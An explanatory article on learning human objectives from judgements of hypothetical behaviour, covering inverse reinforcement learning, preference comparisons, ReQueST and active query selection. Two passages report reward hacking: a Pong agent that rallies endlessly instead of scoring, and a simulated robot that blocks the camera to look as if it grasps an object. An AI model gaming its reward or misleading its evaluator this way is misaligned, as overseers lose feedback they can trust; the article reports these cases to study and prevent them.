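# Learning human objectives from judgements of hypothetical behaviour

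## What does it mean to learn an objective from judgements of hypothetical behaviour?

Learning an objective from judgements of hypothetical behaviour is a machine learning technique for finding out what a person wants an artificial agent to do. A computer generates examples of behaviour that has not taken place, a person judges how good each one is, and the computer fits a mathematical model of the person's objective to these judgements. The agent then chooses its actions to score highly on that model. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns, usually by trial and error, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Ordinarily a programmer writes the rule that determines the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it, so the person's judgements are used instead.

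### States, actions and rewards

In the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, a small driving game that researchers use as a test bed, the agent must keep a car on the road. It receives a 96-by-96-pixel picture of the car and the track from above. The picture represents the *state*, which is the situation at one moment. An *action* is what the agent does next, given here by three numbers for steering, gas and brake. A sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, which a person can watch as a short clip. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

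A *reward function* gives a number to each step of behaviour, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. The game's built-in reward function subtracts 0.1 for every frame and adds 1000/N for every tile of track the car visits, where N is the total number of tiles. A car that covers the whole track in 732 frames therefore scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8 points. The total reward over a trajectory is its *return*.

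A passenger would want something else from the same car, such as gentle cornering and keeping all the wheels off the grass. Writing these preferences as a numerical function is harder than it looks. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list what a driver on a highway trades off, including following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although both could drive, they did not believe they could say confidently how much weight each factor should get. A *reward model* is an estimate of that function that a computer learns from evidence about what the person wants.

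Abbeel and Ng argue for estimating a reward function rather than having the computer copy what a good driver does, because traffic is different each time and a car that blindly repeated an expert's path would soon hit something. The expert's reasons for taking that path still apply in new traffic, and a reward function is an attempt to write those reasons down.

### Evidence from demonstrations

The oldest source of evidence discussed here is the *demonstration*, a trajectory that a person carries out to show how a task is done. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from this behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. In the extreme case, a reward function that is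 zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

To infer a human driver's reward function, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm describes each state by a list of features, such as the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features and w is the unknown weight vector. It starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the driver outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy on the reward with those weights, and repeats both steps until the margin is close to zero.

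One of the two authors drove a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. For the style they called "nice", the weights were −0.077 for a collision, −0.044 for driving off the road on the left and +0.032 for the right-hand lane. The first two weights were negative because candidate policies collided and drove off the road on the left, while the driver did neither during those two minutes.

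Absences are weak evidence, and the fifth style hints at how the inference can go wrong. The driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting those in the way. The learned weight for collisions was slightly positive, at +0.009, which would imply that the driver slightly preferred to collide. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learned policy will do about as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown standard, but they guarantee nothing about the weights.

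A later version of the method assumes that the demonstrator makes random mistakes, but makes serious ones less often. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation at the time. It still needs someone who can perform the task, and there may be no such person if the task is to control a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's.

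### Evidence from behaviour the agent has carried out

A person who cannot make a one-legged robot turn a backflip can still tell a good flip from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) relies on this ability to judge behaviour that one can't produce. Researchers had been training systems on people's ratings and rankings for some years, but this method worked with deep neural networks and on far more complex tasks.

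Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in its environment and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to score higher under the current reward model. In the second, a program cuts pairs of clips from the recorded runs (called rollouts) and shows each pair to a person, who says which clip is better. The third refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

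The clips lasted one to two seconds. The person could prefer one, call them equal, or say they couldn't be compared, in which case the program left the pair out. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair, for a total of half an hour to five hours per experiment. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. They also removed signals from which the agent could have learned about the task in other ways, such as the end of an episode when a robot fell over.

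On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward function. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons from people. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because a second or two of that game is hard to understand. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

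Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, and that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. Because a backflip has no true reward function to measure against, the evidence of success is a video and the judgement of the researchers, who made the comparisons themselves and already knew what they wanted. The same procedure used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent in the driving game Enduro to keep level with other cars, although the game itself rewards overtaking them.

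### From comparisons to a reward model

An answer of "the left one" is not a reward. To get from answers to rewards one needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person's answers depend on their reward function, including how often they err. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of two clips, then

P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

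Suppose the car covers two new stretches of road in clip A, for a return of 2, and one in clip B, for a return of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability that the person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. The model therefore predicts that the person will pick the worse clip about one time in four. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Elo chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two ratings predicting who wins. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to an average of zero.

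Training uses the recorded answers to estimate the unknown returns. The computer adjusts the reward model to make those answers as probable as possible, with a penalty of −log P for each answer. If the model gives clip A a return of 2 and clip B a return of 1, an answer of A adds 0.31 to the total penalty and an answer of B adds 1.31. Enough answers of B will close the gap between the two returns or reverse it.

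The formula implies that people almost never make careless mistakes when two clips differ a lot. With a gap of 10, it puts the chance of a wrong answer at about 1 in 22,000, and a single slip carries a penalty of 10, as much as about thirty ordinary answers. But people sometimes slip even when the comparison is easy. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which keeps the chance of a wrong answer at 5 per cent or more and cuts the penalty for that slip to 3.

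The formula also treats the person as adding up the value of each moment, regardless of their order. Nobody claims that people really judge clips this way, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes Bradley-Terry as a widely used approximation. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the same form, but replaces the return with a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose the trajectory's actions, so that comparisons train the policy directly.

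### Evidence from behaviour that has not happened

Learning from recorded rollouts spares the person from performing the task, but the agent still has to act. This is a problem when there are *unsafe states*, which the person wants the agent never to enter. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give the examples of a mobile robot driving into a ditch and an embarrassing email to one's boss. They point out that a method that learns from the agent's own behaviour can learn about such a state only after the agent has been there. A clip of the car's wheels on the grass, for example, exists only if the car has left the road. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, the first clips came from an untrained policy that acts at random, which is harmless in a simulator but would be out of the question on a real road.

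Christiano and colleagues had good reasons for using rollouts anyway. The agent was already producing them during training. The alternative was to start the agent in states the researchers chose, as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had done in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their queries compared two short runs from the same starting point, which makes the question cleaner but requires a simulator that can start anywhere and a list of sensible starting points. Christiano and colleagues did not think this would work for complicated states, because most random combinations of joint angles and speeds, or of pixels, could never occur.

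The researchers had another reason to collect comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, the agent later reached situations that no one had judged, and the reward model's guesses there could be badly wrong. In the game of Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presents this as *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores highly on the reward model but that the person does not want. The remedy was to keep asking about whatever the agent was currently doing, which works well if the agent can safely do it before anyone judges it.

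The remaining option is to generate the clip without anyone carrying out the behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called ReQueST, which composes trajectories using a *learned dynamics model*, a model that predicts from recorded experience what follows from an action. A person can then label a clip of the car on the grass even though no car has driven there. Some danger remains because somebody has to gather the recorded experience, and an agent that does so by exploring at random may drive onto the grass. Reddy and colleagues argue that one dynamics model can serve many tasks, so the data need not be gathered afresh for each, and that records of safe expert driving or past accidents could replace the random exploration.

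Whether behaviour is hypothetical depends on the environment in which the agent is learning. A trajectory is actual if the agent produced it there in the ordinary course of acting, even if that environment is a computer game or a simulation, as it was for the backflipping robot. A *hypothetical trajectory* is one that a program produced for a person to judge. By this standard, Wilson and colleagues were already asking about hypothetical behaviour in 2012, though their simulator was given in advance and a program, not a person, supplied the answers.

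### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Writers also call hypothetical behaviour counterfactual, which can be confusing because the word can describe either the behaviour or the judgement. In the first sense, a person watches a clip of events that never occurred and gives an actual answer. In the second, the behaviour may be real, but the judgement is an answer nobody has given, the one a person *would* give if they had more time, knew more or could see better.

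OpenAI reports a case in which the behaviour was actual but the judgement that mattered was counterfactual. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping. The evaluator judged this favourably, but the judgement that mattered was the one the evaluator would have given with a sense of depth. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth visible, which allowed evaluators to give that better judgement.

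A researcher can collect the answers people actually give about hypothetical behaviour and check them against each other. To learn what people would answer under better conditions, the researcher has to create those conditions, as the white lines did by helping evaluators judge depth, or predict the answers. ReQueST relies on actual answers, while the proposal for approval-directed agents relies on predicted ones, since such an agent would take whatever action a person would rate highest after long reflection. The two kinds of answer can differ for the same clip. Reddy and colleagues warn that a search for informative trajectories can produce ones a person cannot understand if it is not constrained to realistic behaviour. Someone who labels such a clip is giving an actual answer about behaviour that never happened, but might have answered differently if the clip had been clear.

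## What can hypothetical cases reveal that observed behaviour cannot?

Observed behaviour is incomplete evidence of what a person wants, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour and it doesn't cover situations that never arose. Hypothetical questions can help with both problems because the asker chooses the situation. How much they help depends on what one is willing to assume about the person answering.

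### Many rewards, one behaviour

The degeneracy that Ng and Russell described has an exact form. Suppose there are d states, and write the reward function as a list R of d numbers, one for each state. Let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to every other under action a, and P_π the same table for the actions the person actually takes. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem: the person's behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

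(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the person carries on as before. The whole line means that in no state would the person do better by switching to action a for one step. Each state and each alternative action adds one inequality, and every list R that satisfies them all explains the behaviour perfectly.

A reward of zero in every state is consistent with any observed behaviour. If another list of rewards fits the behaviour, it still fits when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added to it. Amin and Singh call this second kind of ambiguity representational and regard it as harmless. For example, an agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) makes the same choices everywhere as one with rewards (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which is the first list with 1 subtracted from each reward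 and the result divided by 3.

They call the harmful kind experimental. In their example, an agent on a grid takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, less than x and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows. Both explanations fit its behaviour, and watching it for longer on the same grid would not show which is right.

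The theorem assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every state, but in practice the learner sees only what the person does in the states they visit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that a perfect demonstrator's behaviour constrains the rewards in unvisited states only by implying that those states are not worth entering. A driver who never enters a ditch therefore gives evidence that ditches are not worth entering, but no evidence on whether they are slightly unpleasant or catastrophic.

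### One question about a trolley

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of the trolley problem, in which a conductor can leave a train on its current track or divert it to another. A consequentialist wants as few people as possible to be harmed. A deontologist, as the example uses the word, will not divert the train onto one person to save several others.

| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
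|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | continue | continue |
| 3 | 0 | divert | divert |
| 1 | 5 | continue | continue |
| 5 | 1 | divert | continue |

Suppose that only situations like the first three rows are common, and that a learner starts with odds of 50:50 between the two reward functions. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a ratio after each observation:

P(what the conductor did, if a consequentialist) / P(what the conductor did, if a deontologist)

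The two reward functions agree in the first three rows, so the ratio is 1 and the odds are still 50:50 after a thousand ordinary days. By then the learner may predict the conductor's ordinary decisions almost perfectly, but it can do no better than chance on the fourth row.

If we ask the conductor about a hypothetical case with five people on the current track and one on the other, and the answer matches the conductor's values 90 per cent of the time, a consequentialist will say "divert" with probability 0.9 and a deontologist with probability 0.1. An answer of "divert" therefore multiplies the odds that the conductor is a consequentialist by 9, from 50:50 to 90:10, or 9:1. A second, independent answer of "divert" multiplies them by 9 again, to 81:1, which is a probability of nearly 99 per cent. If the second answer contradicts the first, the odds return to 50:50.

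The second answer adds evidence only if it is independent of the first. Someone asked the same question again a minute later will probably repeat their first answer to be consistent, and then the odds stay at 90:10. A variant with different numbers of people, asked on another day, would give more independent evidence.

The hypothetical question is useful because a real train with five people ahead of it and one on the siding may never come, and nobody should stage the situation. If it did occur, observing the person's choice would separate the two reward functions just as well, and perhaps better, since people do not always act as they say they would in hypothetical cases. The example is easy because it has only two candidate reward functions and one obvious case on which they differ. A learner whose reward model is a neural network has to search for cases that separate the candidates.

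One of Reddy and colleagues' simulated tests has the same structure as the trolley example. An agent on a flat map starts in the lower left corner, near its goal, and a trap lies in the upper right. Ordinary runs from that corner rarely reach the trap, so a reward model that marks it as unsafe fits the runs no better than one that doesn't. Models trained on such runs predictably made the mistake of treating movement up and to the right, past the goal, as good behaviour. Synthesised queries could cover any point on the map, including the trap, and models trained on them marked the trap correctly. The test shows that the logic of the trolley example works in a program, but it reveals little about people, because the simulated user always labelled states correctly and the researchers chose the starting corner so that runs would rarely reach the trap.

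### Skill, habit and disaster

Demonstrations are limited by people's abilities as well as by rarity. The backflip experiment relied on people who could recognise a movement that they could not perform. When something is missing from a demonstration, the person may dislike it or may be unable to do it. A novice driver who never overtakes on the motorway might have either reason, and if the novice improves, the same behaviour means different things at different times. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a program that watches someone who is still learning a task and tries to infer what they want. They prove that an inference method has guarantees under some assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible otherwise.

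Even a competent demonstrator's behaviour may reflect habit more than preference. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want a car to drive the way they do. Fifteen students drove a simulated 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning left at a light. In a later session, they sat as passengers while the simulated car carried out six of these tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own.

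The researchers did not tell the passengers that one of the four driving styles was their own. Some people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving by the jitter caused by the simulator's over-sensitive steering and unresponsive brakes, so the researchers adjusted the controls and smoothed the recordings. They also changed the scenery and shuffled the tasks. After the rides, the passengers rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score, based on measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

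Nine of the 15 drivers preferred a style other than their own on at least one test, and the preferred styles were more defensive on average (p = .0121). Depending on the test, 80 to 93 per cent of the 15 preferred the style they *thought* was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. How defensive their preferred style was correlated at 0.86 with how defensive the style they thought was theirs was. The style they thought was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with their actual driving. An algorithm that learned their objectives from their driving would have given several of them a car too aggressive for their taste.

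This study had only 15 participants, and its statistical test treats each person's four driving tests as independent, which overstates the amount of evidence. Analysed separately, only two of the four tests showed a significant difference, and on another, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Participants also had only four styles to choose from, so they couldn't ask for something in between. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a later study in which at least some participants wanted a car that matched their own driving.

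The result does not prove that the ratings were right and the driving wrong. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people prefer lower speeds when somebody else is in control, so a person might want one thing as a driver and another as a passenger. In that case, the demonstrations were accurate evidence of what people want as drivers, which is the wrong objective for a car that carries them as passengers. Self-image may also have affected the ratings. Someone who believes they are a careful driver may rate the careful ride highly for that reason. The safest conclusion is that how people drive can differ from the driving they rate highly, and that a designer who has only the driving data will not notice the difference.

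Finally, hypothetical cases can reveal preferences that would be unsafe to demonstrate. To show by driving that hitting a cyclist is far worse than hitting a parked car, a person would have to choose between them on a road. Accident records cannot replace this choice, because most people who crash did not mean to, and an algorithm that treats every action as an attempt to get something desirable would draw the wrong lesson from them. A person can instead compare two synthesised clips, one of each collision, without any real collision taking place.

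### Changing the situation instead of watching longer

Amin and Singh address the ambiguity on the grid by adding walls and watching the same agent again. In one altered grid, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent settles for y, four steps away, when x is 11 steps away. With the discount factor of 0.8 that they use in their simulations, this choice implies that y is worth at least 0.8⁷ of x, or about a fifth.

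If an experimenter could impose any rules of movement at all, a few such changes would be enough to recover the whole reward function, up to the harmless choice of units. The procedure has two stages:

1. Find the best and the worst state. The experimenter links the states in pairs so that in each state the agent can either stay or hop to its partner. The agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. Each round halves the number of candidates, as in a knockout tournament.
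2. Place every other state on the scale between them. In state s the agent can stay where it is or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it accepts, the experimenter makes the gamble worse, and if it declines, better. The value of α at which the agent switches gives the reward of s.

Each round covers all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the accuracy required. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twenty environments are enough.

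Nobody has that much control over roads, and Amin and Singh call it unrealistic. They therefore also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square is worth 10 to the agent, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With the best single maze they tried, the estimate for at least one square was still off by more than 5. They also give an algorithm for choosing a series of mazes, which picks each time the maze that will rule out the largest volume of reward functions in the worst case. They prove that it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that if a demonstrator's choices keep a certain amount of randomness, observing them in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, resolves the ambiguity.

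Hypothetical questions can cover environments that nobody can build. A designer cannot rebuild a city to find out how a passenger weighs speed against comfort, but can show the passenger clips of a city that does not exist. Amin and Singh's proofs do not cover this directly, because their learner only observes behaviour and never asks questions. Their reasoning carries over if a person's answer about an invented situation matches what the person would do in it, an assumption the original proofs do not need.

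### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues ask what a learner would still not know about a reward function after seeing unlimited data of a given kind. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they would produce exactly the same data, and the more reward functions a kind of data leaves indistinguishable, the less it reveals.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined |
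|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions best where the demonstrator went, and nearly everything elsewhere |
| Demonstrations with errors that become rarer as they become costlier | Shaping; how the reward for an action divides among its possible outcomes; all unreachable steps |
| Comparisons, with errors of the same kind, between whole trajectories from a normal start | Shaping, with the same bonus for every starting state; all unreachable steps |
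| Comparisons, with errors of the same kind, between fragments that can start anywhere | Only steps that the environment makes impossible |
| Comparisons without errors between such fragments | Impossible steps and the scale of the rewards, and in some environments much of the spacing between them |

Shaping means paying a bonus for entering a state and taking it back when the agent leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

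Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and Φ is the bonus attached to each state. A driver who gains 5 points on reaching a junction and loses them on leaving has no new reason to go there, so shaping never changes which behaviour is best.

The ambiguity about outcomes can do more damage. Suppose overtaking succeeds half of the time. A reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure averages zero, and so does −10 for success and 10 for failure, so a demonstrator would behave identically under both. If the learned reward function is then used in a faster car that succeeds nine times out of ten, the averages become 8 and −8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's rules of movement differ from the old ones, a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly may assign any expected reward to an action. The result requires rewards that can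 depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. People who compare clips see whether the overtaking succeeded, so their comparisons show which outcome they prefer.

The difference between the third and fourth rows of the table is the most relevant to hypothetical cases. A step is reachable if the agent can get to it from one of its normal starting points. Comparisons of trajectories that begin at those points do not constrain the rewards of unreachable steps. Comparisons of fragments can begin anywhere, for instance with a car already skidding on a kind of road that the training track does not contain. They determine the reward of every physically possible step. Because the two fragments in a pair can differ in length, these comparisons also determine the zero point of the reward, which comparisons between clips of equal length cannot do.

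The extra information from hypothetical cases is often unnecessary. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data, including demonstrations, are enough to work out the best behaviour for an agent that will act only in the environment where it learned. Asking about unusual situations is therefore most useful when the agent will face conditions its training did not include.

Oddly, the table shows that comparisons with errors reveal more than comparisons without them. Suppose an action can end in one of three ways. Perfect answers reveal the order of the endings but not whether their rewards are 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. This matters to an agent that must choose between the middle ending for certain and an even chance of the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the agent should take it if the middle ending is worth 1 but not if it is worth 9. When the person makes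 errors, how often they give the wrong answer shows how close two rewards are. But the learner can work out that distance only if mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly and the person answers each question an unlimited number of times, and neither is true of real people. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only if the choice model is correct.

### Answers are behaviour too

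In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider how to infer a person's preferences without a choice model. They describe the person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which represents everything that turns the person's wants into actions, including biases, ignorance and mistakes. The planner maps R to the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. The learner knows π and has to work out both p and R.

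Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. A man who takes an umbrella on every wet morning may want to stay dry, or he may want to get soaked and plan badly. Behaviour alone cannot exclude the second explanation, and observing him in more situations need not help, because a bad planner can fit those too. This limits what an agent trying to serve him can guarantee. Whatever policy it adopts, under some reward function its loss will be at least half the largest loss that any policy could incur under any reward function.

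The obvious reply is that the second explanation is perverse and that one should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find three very short explanations of any policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
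- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Any explanation contains enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself, and these three are barely longer than it. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and the planner minimises instead of maximising. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

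The remaining step in the argument is a conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a realistic account of human bias would need. In one experiment, for example, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to state how strong this effect is for each person and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument does not depend on it entirely, because an explanation that gives the person the opposite wants is as simple as the sensible one.

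The theorem applies to answers too, because answering a question is behaviour. The inference in the trolley calculation depended entirely on the figure of 90 per cent, here called r. An answer of "divert" multiplies the odds by r / (1 − r), which is 9 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the answer provides no evidence. If r is 0.1, because the person deliberately misleads researchers, the ratio is 1/9 and the same answer is good evidence that the person is a deontologist. A learner that considers 0.9 and 0.1 equally likely stays at 50:50 after any number of answers. A learner that is 95 per cent sure r is 0.9, and otherwise expects 0.1, can approach odds of 19:1 but cannot exceed them, however many answers it gets.

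We also can't simply ask people how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. They also note that some participants in a classic decision-making study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

But nobody learns preferences without assumptions, and the question is how strong these have to be. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is no reason for despair. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will settle the rest. They call a 2019 attempt promising because it starts by assuming random error and then adjusts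 its model of the planner to fit a person who errs systematically.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example of what such assumptions can achieve. Their program allows for people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation, and it infers both these failings and the person's preferences from movements around a small grid. Its conclusions were of the same kinds as those of impartial human judges given the same movements. This makes the assumptions look like common sense, although the program and the judges could both be wrong.

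*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that if a learner treats a person's systematic errors as random, it can do worse than if it had not learned from the person at all. It also finds that a correctly modelled irrational person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, since some biases make behaviour vary more with the reward.

The case for hypothetical questions is comparative. Learning from demonstrations and learning from answers both require a model of how a person's wants lead to actions, but the models cover different things. A model of a driver's behaviour has to allow for reaction times, clumsiness, habit, poor planning and whatever the driver failed to notice. When someone judges a finished clip, the model can leave out the driver's skill and planning, because the clip already shows what happened. It still has to assume that the person understood the clip, which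 isn't always true, and that they honestly report what they think of it. In the trolley example, knowing that r is above a half is enough to tell which way an answer shifts the odds, but calculating how far requires an estimate of r itself.

One way to get that estimate is to ask about everyday cases too, where a person's answers can be compared with what they do. This works least well where the questions are most useful. A conductor's answers about an empty siding may match their conduct every time, but that agreement is a poor guide to how reliably they would answer about a choice between five people on one track and one on the other. That question was asked because there is no such conduct to observe, so the answer cannot be checked in the same way.

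## How should the next hypothetical question be chosen?

Suppose a passenger is comfortable up to some speed between 0 and 100 km/h on a particular road, and a computer can learn this limit only by asking whether a given speed is too fast. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, seven answers locate the limit to within 1 km/h, because halving the range seven times divides it by 128. Asking about random speeds takes about 200 answers to do as well on average. Once the range has shrunk to 5 km/h, 19 out of 20 random speeds fall outside it, and the computer can already predict the answers to those questions.

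Random questions are inefficient, which matters because most objectives involve several such quantities and few people will answer hundreds of questions to set up a car. Halving has a different weakness, which is that its last questions require distinctions the passenger can't make, such as whether 72 km/h is too fast when 71 is not. A wrong answer then sends the search into the wrong half of the range. A good rule for choosing questions has to account for both how much a correct answer would reveal and how likely the person is to give one.

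### What an answer is worth

Ideally, the next question would be the one that most improves what the agent goes on to do. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the *value of information*:

VOI(Q) = E_q[ max_π E[R(π) | q] ] − max_π E[R(π)]

Here Q is the question, q is the answer, π is a policy and R(π) is the return of that policy under the person's own reward function. The first term is the return the agent can expect if it gets the answer before choosing a policy, and the second is the return it can expect if it chooses now.

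For example, a car can drive briskly or gently, and its passenger is equally likely to be hurried or nervous. The style that suits the passenger is worth 10 and the other is worth nothing. If the car doesn't ask, the expected value is 5 whichever style it picks. If the passenger's answer is right nine times in ten, following it raises the expected value to 9, so the question is worth 4. A question about how the car should behave on a ferry it will never board is worth nothing if the answer wouldn't affect any other decision.

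Suppose instead that the learner is already 95 per cent sure that the passenger is nervous. An answer of "hurried" raises the probability of a hurried passenger from 5 to 32 per cent, which is not enough to change the car's style, so this question on its own is also worth nothing. But a second, independent answer of "hurried" would raise the probability to 81 per cent, and then the car should drive briskly. A pair of questions can therefore be valuable even if neither is valuable on its own, but a learner that considers only the next question would never ask them.

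Nobody can compute the value of information for a realistic task, because each "max" in the formula stands for finding the best policy, which usually means training an agent. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) chose their questions from a list of 500,000 pairs of trajectories. With two possible answers to each question, computing the exact value of every one would take a million training runs before the person saw the first question. Planning several questions ahead multiplies the work. Bıyık and colleagues note that finding the most informative sequence of questions is, in general, NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves large cases in a reasonable time.

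Practical methods therefore choose one question at a time, scoring the candidates with an acquisition function that takes less computation. No single function is always best. Reddy and colleagues proposed four such functions for ReQueST and found that the usefulness of each depended on the task and on how much data they had already collected.

### Removing possible reward functions

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, synthesise each question from scratch. Their test case is a simulated road with two cars, where the person judges how one of them should drive. The reward is a weighted sum of five features: staying on the road, keeping to a lane, speed, pointing along the road and avoiding the other car. The unknown quantity is the list of weights, w. The learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible lists of weights,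 which records how uncertain it still is. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of weight lists from the current distribution. At the start, every list of length 1 or less is equally likely, where length means the length of w as a vector.
2. Search for a scenario and two trajectories that score highly on the acquisition function. The scenario sets where both cars start and how the other car drives. The two trajectories differ only in how the person's car drives.
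3. Show the person both trajectories and ask which they prefer.
4. Multiply the probability of each weight list by the probability that someone with those weights would have given this answer.

The last step uses the Bradley-Terry model. In an example with two features, speed and distance from the other car, clip A scores 2 more on speed than clip B and 1 less on distance. For someone with weights of 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for distance, A's return is 1.5 higher, so they would prefer A with probability 0.82. For someone with the weights reversed, A's return is 0.3 lower and the probability is 0.43. If the person prefers A, the odds in favour of the first set of weights over the second roughly double. The second set remains plausible, because someone with those weights would still choose A 43% of the time.

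The acquisition function is called *volume removal*. The volume removed is the amount by which the multiplication in step 4 reduces the total probability, before the learner rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the person prefers A, the share removed equals the probability the learner had given to B, and vice versa. Sadigh and colleagues maximise the smaller of these two shares, which means choosing a pair for which the learner's predictions of the two answers are as close to equally likely as possible.

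This score changes smoothly with the cars' starting positions and with the steering and acceleration in each clip. The computer can therefore adjust them a little at a time to raise the score, and the clips it produces always obey the physics of the simulator. The method chooses one question at a time. If we ignore errors in sampling and searching, it removes at least 95 per cent of the volume that the best possible strategy would, provided that it asks three times as many questions.

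In the simulated tests, an ideal user with known weights answered the questions. Sadigh and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones, on a scale where 0 is the starting level and 1 is perfect agreement. Their method came significantly closer than one that picked scenarios at random, and it also beat one that picked the best question from a ready-made set.

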